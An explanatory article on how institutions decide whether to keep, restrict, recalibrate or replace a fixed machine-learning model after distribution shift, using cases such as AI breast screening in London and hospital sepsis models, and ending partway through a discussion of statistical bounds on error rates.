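# Deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable when a deployed AI system meets unfamiliar inputs

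## What has to be decided when inputs stop resembling the training data?

A machine-learning model makes predictions using a rule that its developer derived from past examples. Users apply the rule to new cases, often for years, and sometimes in places or on equipment that the examples never covered. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. After such a shift, the error rate from the developer's tests may no longer hold, and somebody has to decide whether to keep using the model, for what, and with which precautions. Researchers working on a separate problem try to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, a model's ability to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The decision discussed here concerns a fixed model, whose parameters stay the same while its use is under review.

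### A new scanner and an old model

In UK breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and say whether the woman should come back for further tests. A panel arbitrates, in many services only when the two disagree. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model that might replace one of the readers. The model computes a score from four images, and a threshold converts the score into "recall" or "no recall". In the records of 115,973 women, most of them from 2015 and 2016, the model recalled 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The two machines imaged different women, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the machine, but Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap as a distribution shift.

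In the winter of 2023–24 the team ran the system at two London services without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold on data from about eight years earlier. After roughly two weeks the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. Follow-up takes years, so nobody could yet tell how many of the extra recalls were false alarms and how many were cancers the readers had missed. The team judged the threshold by the recall rate instead and adjusted it, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service met that target, at 6.7% against 4.7%, but the second was still far above it, at 10% against 4.7%.

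Images from the newer machine are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs if such images were rare or absent in the training data, which is a matter of degree. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammography collection in which one software version of the older Hologic machine accounts for 45.8% of studies, and versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the newer machine account for 1.8% and 2.5%. The two-point limit is a crude acceptance criterion, a stated maximum level of error or risk at which an institution permits a use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the protective measures, which here are the new threshold, the human reader and the arbitration panel.

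### Three things that can change

Write $x$ for the input (the images) and $y$ for the true answer (cancer or no cancer). The cases that reach a service follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y|x)\,P(x) = P(x|y)\,P(y)$$

The error rate of a model $f$ is the total probability of the cases it gets wrong, $P(f(x) \neq y)$. With $f$ fixed, the error rate can change only if the distribution of cases changes.

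In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays put:

$$P_{train}(x) \neq P_{use}(x), \quad P_{train}(y|x) = P_{use}(y|x)$$

A change of scanner is the standard example of covariate shift, in which $P(x)$ changes but $P(y|x)$ stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds changes in acquisition protocols and patient populations. Errors can rise because more cases now fall in a region where the model was always weak. But a scanner change fits the definition imperfectly. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) considers the patient's unobserved anatomy and separates population shift, in which the anatomy itself differs, from acquisition shift, in which the same anatomy produces a different image. If new processing software makes healthy dense tissue look the way tumours used to look, the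 same image now indicates something different, so $P(y|x)$ has changed too.

In label shift, or prevalence shift, the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before:

$$P_{train}(y) \neq P_{use}(y), \quad P_{train}(x|y) = P_{use}(x|y)$$

*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a model trained on a set of chest X-rays that were 48.4% abnormal and then used at a Vietnamese hospital where 27.9% were abnormal. If only the frequencies had changed, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of abnormality for every image by (0.279/0.721)/(0.484/0.516), or about 0.41. An X-ray with a 50% probability of being abnormal in training would have a probability of about 29% at the hospital. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are truly abnormal with the share of abnormal images flagged, fell from 0.831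 in the original test to 0.653 at the hospital. If the model erred equally often on normal and abnormal images, and the original test had the same mix as the training set, the change in frequencies alone would lower F1 to roughly 0.74, so other differences probably contributed. The paper mentions different machines, extra clinical information that the hospital's radiologists had, and rib and collarbone fractures, which were common among the missed cases and made up 0.46% of the training examples.

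Concept shift is a change in what a given input implies:

$$P_{train}(x) = P_{use}(x), \quad P_{train}(y|x) \neq P_{use}(y|x)$$

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a patchy opacity on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Terminology varies across the literature, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. For example, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in $P(y|x)$.

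### What an institution can see before it has the answers

A shift detector is a test that flags inputs, or a stream of inputs, as unlike the training data. This doesn't require any patient's diagnosis. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes one type that compares the model's output scores on old and new cases, and another that passes the images through a neural network and compares the resulting features.

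Label shift can be detected indirectly through the share of cases a model flags. If the model still catches a share $s$ of positive cases and still wrongly flags a share $a$ of negative ones, then the share it flags overall is $q = sp + a(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prevalence, and anyone who knows $s$ and $a$ can solve for $p$. But a new scanner that inflates every score also raises $q$, so a higher $q$ could come from either cause. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that corrects scores from a new scanner by mapping them onto the old distribution of scores. The method needs no diagnoses, but it assumes that prevalence is about the same at both sites. Where the cause of the shift is unclear, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues advise against using it automatically without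 further investigation. In London the cause was certainly mixed, because the machines, the readers' habits and the case mix had all changed.

Pure concept shift changes the relation between inputs and correct answers but not the inputs themselves, so it cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained before vaccination to predict death from COVID-19 would overestimate the risk afterwards. The X-rays may look no different. *CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for imaging models, assumes that the relation between image and answer is fixed.

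In practice, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes often comes with visible changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares alerts from a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. These figures do not show whether sepsis had become more common or fever had stopped being a good sign of it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee, report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee concluded the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed and switched off the hospital's sepsis model in April 2020.

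True answers eventually show whether a system's predictions were right, but they can take days or years to arrive. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models in one healthcare organisation. Confirmation took one to three days for a model that predicted transfer to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for one that supported outpatient diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up for their fullest count of cancers.

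### Uncertain about what?

A prediction can be uncertain because the input does not determine the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks data or knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Kelly and colleagues' model flagged 25.0% of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds, and some of the rest may have left no trace on the mammogram. More training images would not help with those, though a different kind of scan might. A new scanner mostly adds epistemic uncertainty. A model trained on only a handful of its images may make errors on them that a few thousand more would correct. The distinction matters for the decision because waiting for evidence is worthwhile only where evidence can reduce the uncertainty.

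The decision also depends on whether the uncertainty is about one prediction or about the model's error rate. A model may give one woman an 8% chance of cancer, but the estimate that it finds 90% of cancers on this scanner has its own margin of error, which can be wide even when every individual score looks confident. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150–200 screen-detected cancers, from some 10,000–15,000 examinations, are needed to measure sensitivity for a subgroup to within five percentage points either way. Their entire London deployment yielded 73, which at a sensitivity near 90% gives a margin of about seven points, and only after pooling both services and both thresholds.

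A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies across groups of predictions, so that about 10% of the cases given a 10% probability turn out positive. Calibration differs from the ability to rank cases by risk. A model that gave every woman the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out who needs a biopsy. A model can also rank well while its probabilities are badly wrong, which is roughly what happened with a new scanner in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments. Ranking held up, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency grew from 0.13 to 0.29. Kopanitsa found that calibration also worsened first in ordinary hospital use. For a model that predicted deterioration on the wards, the calibration slope (1 is ideal, and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme) fell from 1.01 to 0.88 within six months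 and later to 0.71. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then to 0.78. One of the four models, which worked from scans, lost proportionally more of its ranking ability, so calibration worsening first is a tendency at best. All of this hospital evidence also comes from one organisation.

### The available decisions

An institution with a fixed model can keep using it unchanged, and this often happens by default. Kopanitsa's four systems ran for 18 to 24 months with the same parameters and thresholds while their calibration decayed. The institution can also make a modest change by moving the threshold, as the London team did. This changes only what people do with the model's scores.

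Alternatively, the institution can narrow the system's uses. A product's intended use is the purpose, users and population for which someone has authorised or documented it. A hospital can set stricter limits, for instance by excluding the new scanner until it has local results. Google's system already excluded women with breast implants and images below a certain size. Engineers of automated vehicles similarly list the conditions under which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD).

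Deferral works case by case. The model passes some inputs to a person or another procedure and acts on the rest. The share it acts on is its coverage. Exclusion and deferral both require a fallback, an action fixed in advance for the cases the model is not allowed to handle. In the screening workflow, the fallback is a human second reader, so a service that adopts the model still needs one.

Suspending the model, as Michigan did, moves every case to the fallback. A suspended model can keep running silently, so the institution can collect evidence without exposing patients to risk from the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before moving it to any new clinical setting. Finally, the institution can replace the model with a retrained version, a competing model or an older method, but must then ask the same questions about the replacement.

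### Who decides, and with what knowledge

The developer knows the training data and the original test results, but usually does not know when a hospital has bought a scanner or when the scanner's manufacturer has updated the image processing. Roschewitz and colleagues stress that such updates are often outside the developer's control. When they simulated an update by sharpening the images, the model's balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed abruptly.

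The regulator sees the evidence developers submit and sets the terms of authorised use, but it does not monitor recall rates week by week. It also limits what others may do, because medical device rules require strict control of a cleared product. A hospital with a good statistical correction for its scores may need a change protocol agreed with the regulator before using that correction.

The deploying organisation knows its equipment, patients, staffing and local alert rates, but it seldom knows the details of the training data, and its own records may have gaps. Kelly and colleagues found that demographic data at screening sites were inconsistent or incomplete, which made errors in small groups hard to measure. The individual user sees the patient and can notice when an alert makes no clinical sense. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to report such mismatches to a governance committee,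 but they also cite evidence that over-reliance on a mammography aid made radiologists worse at finding disease. Users who have come to rely too much on a model therefore can't be counted on to notice its errors.

### Why the same estimate can support different decisions

Even if all these parties agreed on the numbers, they could reasonably make different decisions, because their alternatives to the model may differ. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* looks at a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Per 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, the model was associated with one more missed case and seven more false alarms than among patients from its training period. In an invented example, two units accept this estimate. One has enough nurses for regular bedside checks that match the model's original accuracy, so it has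 good reason to switch the model off. The other is short of staff and, without the model, would miss three more cases per 100 patients than the model did in its early years, so it has good reason to keep it even though the model's performance has worsened.

In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, using the model as second reader cut total reading time by 32% but increased the number of arbitration reads by 60%. That is much more attractive to a screening service that lacks readers than to one whose arbitration panel is already the bottleneck.

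Costs and alternatives do not explain all the disagreement. Across the five services in the older records, the model recalled about 65 women per 1,000 and detected 9.3 cancers, while the first reader recalled 55 and detected 7.5. Two services with identical staff and budgets could still disagree about whether finding 1.8 more cancers justifies recalling ten more women, most of them healthy. A larger study would make these figures more precise but would not settle that disagreement. Kelly and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each service, considering what they call its "screening ethos", and they list the choice between more detection and fewer false alarms among the questions still open.

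## Could better generalisation make the decision unnecessary?

If research on OOD generalisation succeeded completely, a hospital could install a new scanner and keep its old model, threshold and error estimate. Most of this work is on domain generalisation. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one wildlife camera. Researchers train a model on several domains and test it on another that contributed no training data, labelled or unlabelled.

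They compare each new method with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. ERM pools the examples from all the training domains and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong prediction:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

### How the methods work

Invariant-feature methods penalise a network when its internal features differ between training domains. CORAL compares the features' means and covariances. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, and trains the first network to make the domain hard to guess. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. If a tumour detector relies partly on the colour of the tissue stain, the best weight for colour will probably differ between hospitals, so IRM penalises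 using it. All these methods assume that whatever stayed the same across the training hospitals will stay the same at the next one.

Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst domain. The usual version is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$:

$$\min_f \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

This protects a group that was rare in training, which ERM can neglect with little effect on average performance. It offers less protection for a domain absent from the training data.

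Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with random crops, flips and colour changes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as feature removal, since a network that sees the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. Augmentation helps if the developer happens to alter the property that will change in use.

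With large-scale pretraining, developers start from a model already trained on a huge general dataset and fine-tune it on their own task. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that it keeps features that might be useful on new domains. For images, the most common choice is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from about 400 million pairs.

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Some versions recompute the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. Others adjust the parameters to make predictions more confident, which can entrench errors if the confident predictions are wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered self-adapting algorithms promising. But such algorithms are awkward for institutions, because the model that scores a patient in June may differ from the one the hospital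 tested in May.

### What the benchmarks found

By 2020 researchers had published results on these problems for more than thirty algorithms, often using different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, whose first version covered nine algorithms, including ERM, and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy of 67.0% by more than one percentage point. CORAL averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%.

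Results depended a good deal on how developers tuned the method. On a dataset of digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the settings were chosen using data from the training domains. When the settings were chosen using labelled data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM therefore had an advantage only when tuned with local labels, which an institution facing a new domain usually doesn't have.

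*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications. On one, a model that looks for tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on slides from familiar hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all did worse than ERM on this dataset, although results varied by six to eight points between runs. Group DRO helped with detecting toxic online comments, where it raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%, against an average of 92.2% over all comments. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reported similar results in clinical data. Improvements over ERM were significant only where the training data contained an extremely strong misleading correlation, and even then performance stayed poor.

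Koh and colleagues also point out that a model may do worse at a new site because the site is unfamiliar or because its cases are harder, which matters for any local evaluation. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count in dense fields regardless of the model's training data. To separate the two causes, they trained some models partly on data from the new distribution. For satellite images of land use, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. An agency that needed 80% would reject both models, and better generalisation would do little to change that.

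Methods have since improved somewhat, but unevenly. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed exercise with 7,402 networks, using models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They call the gains over ERM marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Training on the target conditions themselves gave 99.9%. One method that led several of the kitchen-video tests came last on motors, below ERM, so a factory could not have relied on the video results to choose a method.

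### What pretraining changed

Scores on the older image benchmarks have risen with large pretrained models, but researchers disagree about how much of the rise is due to generalisation. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suspected that CLIP does well on sketches and paintings because its training data contains so many of them. They extracted 57 million natural photographs from a web dataset of about 200 million images, at least 16 million of which were such renditions. CLIP trained on the photographs alone did noticeably worse on renditions. However, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a diverse mix of domains helped even when the mix excluded the test domain, so familiarity with the exact style does not seem to fully explain CLIP's performance.

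Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on well-matched images and could be almost zero on badly matched ones. Some methods beat a model trained on the target domain when tested on well-matched images. Every method struggled on badly matched ones, where the recent CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of older techniques.

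A hospital needs to know whether a model works on images from its scanner, regardless of whether the model generalises or saw similar images in pretraining. The hospital can't use the matching score to sort new cases in advance, because the score requires the correct label.

It is unclear whether specialised training still improves a strong pretrained model. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that its own method scored 4.1 points above ERM and 8.4 above CLIP without fine-tuning. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when the pretrained model is already strong, the gains from competing methods often nearly vanish or turn negative, while its own method still helps. Both papers are promoting a method, so their results warrant some caution. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests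 that the standard image benchmarks have become too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data overlap with them. For text, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that none of the seven standard fixes tested on detectors of malicious prompts closed an 8.4-point gap.

### Equal test scores, different models

Even a good test score may not show which cues a particular model relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on familiar data. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, may produce models that rely on different cues. Testing on familiar data cannot reveal this difference.

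Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. Dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious lesions with ink, and one skin-cancer model learned to rely on the ink. Every well-trained model would learn that cue, because it predicts cancer in the training images. With underspecification, the training procedure may return an unsound model even though a sound one with an equally good score exists. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

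On some shifts the worry is smaller. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on new data. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the points often fell close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{old}) + b$$

If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were −0.5, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have about 87% on new data, and one with 99% would have about 97%. The line explained 98.4% of the variation for satellite images from later years. When the fit is this close, the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data is very likely the best choice after the shift too, even though its accuracy drops.

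The tissue slides were an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing, and a hospital that knew only a model's accuracy on familiar hospitals could not have told whether it would do better than that. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation can also reverse. With enough wrong labels in the training data, models that fitted those labels exactly and scored better on familiar data did worse on new data. Stopping training early avoided the reversal in a satellite-image experiment.

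D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the specific behaviour a use requires. A tester can compare results across subgroups, use data collected with a different instrument, or change an input property that should not affect the prediction and see whether the prediction changes. The results apply only to the trained model that was tested, so an institution needs to test a second model separately, even if it comes from the same code and data.

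### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy at a new site from unlabelled inputs alone, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence in its answers, so a mean confidence of 84% gives an estimated accuracy of 84%. This assumes that the model is still calibrated, but in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments it was badly miscalibrated for the new scanner.

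A variant uses a confidence cut-off chosen from old labelled data. If the model got 900 of 1,000 old cases right, the analyst sets the cut-off so that 900 of the 1,000 score above it. If 780 of 1,000 new cases score above it, the estimated accuracy on the new cases is 78%. The confidence scores no longer have to be true probabilities, but the share above the cut-off must still match the share of correct answers on the new cases.

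Importance weighting reuses the $n$ old labelled cases and counts each in proportion to how common its type is at the new site:

$$\hat{A}_{new} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{use}(x_i)}{P_{train}(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might be right for 80% of women with dense breasts and 95% of others. If women with dense breasts make up 20% of the old cases and 40% of the new ones, the estimated accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The method assumes pure covariate shift and needs old examples of every type of new case, so it can't estimate accuracy on images from a scanner that did not exist when the developer collected the test data.

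Another approach is to train several models and record how often they agree on old and new data. On some shifts, agreement follows the same line as accuracy, so an analyst can work out $a$ and $b$ from agreement rates, which can be measured without labels. This method should fail where accuracy follows no line, as with the tissue slides.

Under pure concept shift, all of these methods return roughly the old accuracy, however many of the answers have become wrong. Such an estimate can be a good reason to look closer or to suspend a model early, but it seems a weak basis for extending a model to a new population.

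### A better model still needs a limit

Research in this field aims to raise accuracy on new data, but an institution must still decide whether the accuracy it has is enough for a given use. In the motor experiments of Dong and colleagues, the best method averaged 78.2% across four operating conditions, with accuracies of 51.1%, 93.0%, 84.9% and 83.9%. ERM's accuracies in the same conditions were 42.3%, 83.9%, 76.3% and 77.2%. A plant that required 90% accuracy could not use the ERM model under any of the four conditions, and could use the better model under only one. If the plant required 80%, it could use the better model under three. Better generalisation widens the permitted use, but someone still has to choose between 80% and 90%, and to notice that accuracy in the first condition falls far short of both.

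Someone who expects models to keep improving may reply that elaborate restrictions will soon cost more than they save. The fallback makes errors too, and it uses up staff time. Write $e_m$ for the model's error rate on unfamiliar cases, $e_f$ for the fallback's, $L$ for the harm from one error and $c$ for the extra cost of sending a case to the fallback. Excluding the unfamiliar cases is worthwhile only if

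$$(e_m - e_f)\,L > c$$

In an invented example, the fallback is wrong 5% of the time, each error does £1,000 of harm, and using the fallback costs an extra £30 per case. Sending unfamiliar inputs to the fallback then saves money only if the model's error rate on them is above 8%. If the model's error rate is 6%, the restriction wastes money and staff time. There is some evidence that this situation arises. Koh and colleagues left several real shifts out of WILDS because they caused no large drop in performance, including object recognition for driving in new locations. A rule that treated every new location as dangerous would have sent many of those cases to a fallback unnecessarily.

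This is a good argument against excluding unfamiliar cases by default, but a weaker one for having no limits, because it depends on $e_m$, the quantity that the institution usually knows least about. The 8% is itself an acceptance criterion. A model that is robust to one shift also may not be robust to another. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

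### Refit or recalibrate

When accuracy has slipped, an institution can also pay for a better model. Refitting means training again on recent data. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its outputs, which is cheaper and needs fewer labels. A common correction for a stated probability $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The final calibration slope of Kopanitsa's ward-deterioration model was $\beta = 0.71$. With that slope and $\alpha = 0$, recalibration changes a stated risk of 90% to 83% and one of 10% to 17%. The patients stay in the same order, so the ranking score doesn't change. Recalibration is therefore enough if the ranking is still good enough for the use. Otherwise, refitting is worth considering. But because of underspecification, a refitted model may fail in ways its predecessor did not, so it needs new stress tests. It may also need new authorisation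 unless the regulator approved a plan for updates beforehand.

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, turn the choice into a calculation. Their setting is statistical research, in which predictions stand in for outcomes that are expensive to collect, and "recalibrate" there means correcting the final estimate with a small labelled sample. Each option has a mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and a utility:

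$$U = -\mathbb{E}[MSE] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2_{risk} - \frac{\theta}{2}\sigma^2_{ambiguity}$$

Risk is ordinary sampling variation. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how far the old model has drifted, and it affects recalibration but not refitting. The parameters $\lambda$ and $\theta$ measure the user's aversion to risk and ambiguity, respectively. The budget is fixed, so money spent on training can't be spent on data.

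In a simulation, refitting had the lowest expected error, at 0.073, against 0.092 for recalibrating and 0.133 for leaving the model alone. The variances are all below 0.0001, so refitting has the higher utility at every level of aversion the paper plots, yet the rule chose recalibration at the paper's suggested levels. The rule differs because it calculates how an investor would split money between the two options and picks the one with the larger share, and that split is very sensitive to variance. An institution that must pick one option can't hold some of each, as an investor can, so it would probably do better to compare the utilities directly.

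The paper's electricity example has more realistic costs. In 1997 the New South Wales grid joined neighbouring Victoria's, which changed the relation between price and demand. Refitting took $4,000 of a $4,800 budget, leaving enough for eight new price readings. Following the rule meant recalibrating before the merger and refitting afterwards, and refitting did estimate the new relation best, with an MSE of 0.08 against 0.73 for recalibration. It is less clear which method better estimated a data centre's monthly electricity bill. Hoffman and colleagues report that refitting had the smallest total error, about $411,000, yet their estimated bill for the month was about $630,000 too high after refitting and only about $450,000 too low after recalibration.

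Hoffman and colleagues also applied their rule to past data from Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search queries. Google fitted the model on data from 2003 to 2008 and, apart from one poorly documented update in 2009, left it unchanged until the project ended in 2015. During the 2012–13 season, its estimates were about twice the true figure. Using only the data available at each date, the rule favoured refitting for almost none of the range of preferences in 2008, about half of it in 2009 and nearly all of it by 2011. Google never published its costs, so Hoffman and colleagues assumed that a refit would take 5% of the budget. If it had taken 83%, as in the electricity example, the rule might well have recommended refitting later.

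## How much error is acceptable, and who decides?

An institution can refit a model, recalibrate it or leave it alone, but in each case it has to decide whether the resulting error rate is low enough. Five acceptance criteria are in common use, and the same model can meet some and fail others.

In an invented example, a hospital group reads 100,000 scans a year, and its doctors make serious errors on 2% of them. A model that could replace the doctors makes serious errors on 2.3%, but would save £5 per scan, or £500,000 a year. Each serious error causes about £1,000 of harm.

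### Five criteria and one model

An absolute failure rate takes no account of how well the doctors do. The best-known example comes from aviation. For large aircraft, European and American regulators want each failure that would probably cause a fatal crash to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. They derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from the aircraft's own systems, and the regulators assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft:

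$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

If a health regulator limited serious errors to 1%, the hospital group's model would fail, but so would its doctors. The limit would also exclude a better model with an error rate of 1.5%, even though that model would make 500 fewer errors a year than the doctors do. Excluding a better model is a serious fault in medicine, where somebody has to read the scan. It matters less in aviation, because an airline can leave an aircraft on the ground.

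If the model is held to the human standard, the limit is the doctors' 2% error rate, which the model exceeds by 0.3 points. Legislators and ministers tend to choose this standard when a machine takes over a job that the public already lets people do. However, doctors and a model can have the same error rate but make very different errors. Doctors who are new to a scanner make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may catch them, whereas every copy of a model makes the same mistake on the same image. A regulator can partly address this by requiring the model to match people under each condition of use, including the new scanner, as well as on average.

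A non-inferiority margin $\delta$ lets a new method be slightly worse than current practice in return for some other advantage, such as speed. In medical trials the sponsor usually proposes the margin in advance and the regulator reviews it. The new method passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates lies below the margin:

$$\text{upper limit of } (e_{new} - e_{old}) < \delta$$

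Suppose the margin is 0.5 points. If the doctors and the model each read a separate set of 10,000 scans and err at the rates above, the interval reaches 0.7 points and the model fails. With 50,000 scans each, the interval reaches only 0.48 points and the model passes. If each new product only has to come close to its predecessor, accuracy can slowly decline. Three successive losses of 0.3 points take the error rate from 2% to 2.9%, even though every product passes its trial. Regulators can prevent this by comparing every product with the original practice, as long as someone still practises it.

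Under a cost–benefit test, the hospital group should adopt the model if the savings exceed the harm. The model would cause 300 more serious errors a year, which is £300,000 of harm against £500,000 saved, so it passes. The organisation that pays usually does this calculation, whether a health service, a transport department or a bank. The 300 patients might object that they bear the harm while someone else keeps the money. Economists often reply that every limit on error implies some price for harm, and that people can challenge a price more easily when it is written down. This is a good reason to state the price, but the 300 patients would still bear the harm.

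British safety law uses a stricter version. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which courts have interpreted since 1949 as requiring a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If $C$ is the cost, $B$ the value of the harm prevented and $k$ a factor greater than 1, the employer may refuse the measure only if

$$C > kB$$

Suppose a second look at the scans the model finds hardest would cost £500,000 a year and prevent 400 serious errors, a benefit valued at £400,000. It would fail a cost–benefit test. With $k = 3$, the hospital group would have to pay up to £1.2 million, so it would add the second look, and the error rate would fall to 1.9%.

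The employer makes this judgment first, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, can challenge it in court. A fair criticism is that the rule doesn't specify a permitted level of risk, so two hospitals with the same model could lawfully run it at different error rates if their costs differ. The regulator responds by adding ceilings. It normally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce. Unlike a fixed limit, the rule also gets stricter automatically when safety measures become cheaper.

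### What a test without failures can prove

All five criteria need an error rate, and the institution gets that from a test. The best possible result is no failures at all. Suppose another model gets all $n$ of its independent test cases right. If its true error rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

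$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

The cases have to be independent. If a tester takes 3,000 video frames from only 30 drives, frames from the same drive resemble each other and the model tends to get them right or wrong together. A standard correction for groups of $m$ cases with correlation $\rho$ is

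$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%.

Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure is very rare. Demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the reliability of components. If two independent channels each fail about three times in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for two copies of a neural network, because an unfamiliar image that causes an error in one will cause the same error in the other. For software, aviation regulators generally ask for evidence of how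 carefully the developer specified, built and checked it, rather than assigning a failure probability.

The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose that 5% of them will be of a kind absent from the test. The model's error rate on those could be anything up to 100%. If $\pi$ is their share and $u$ is the bound for familiar inputs, then the overall error rate $E$ satisfies

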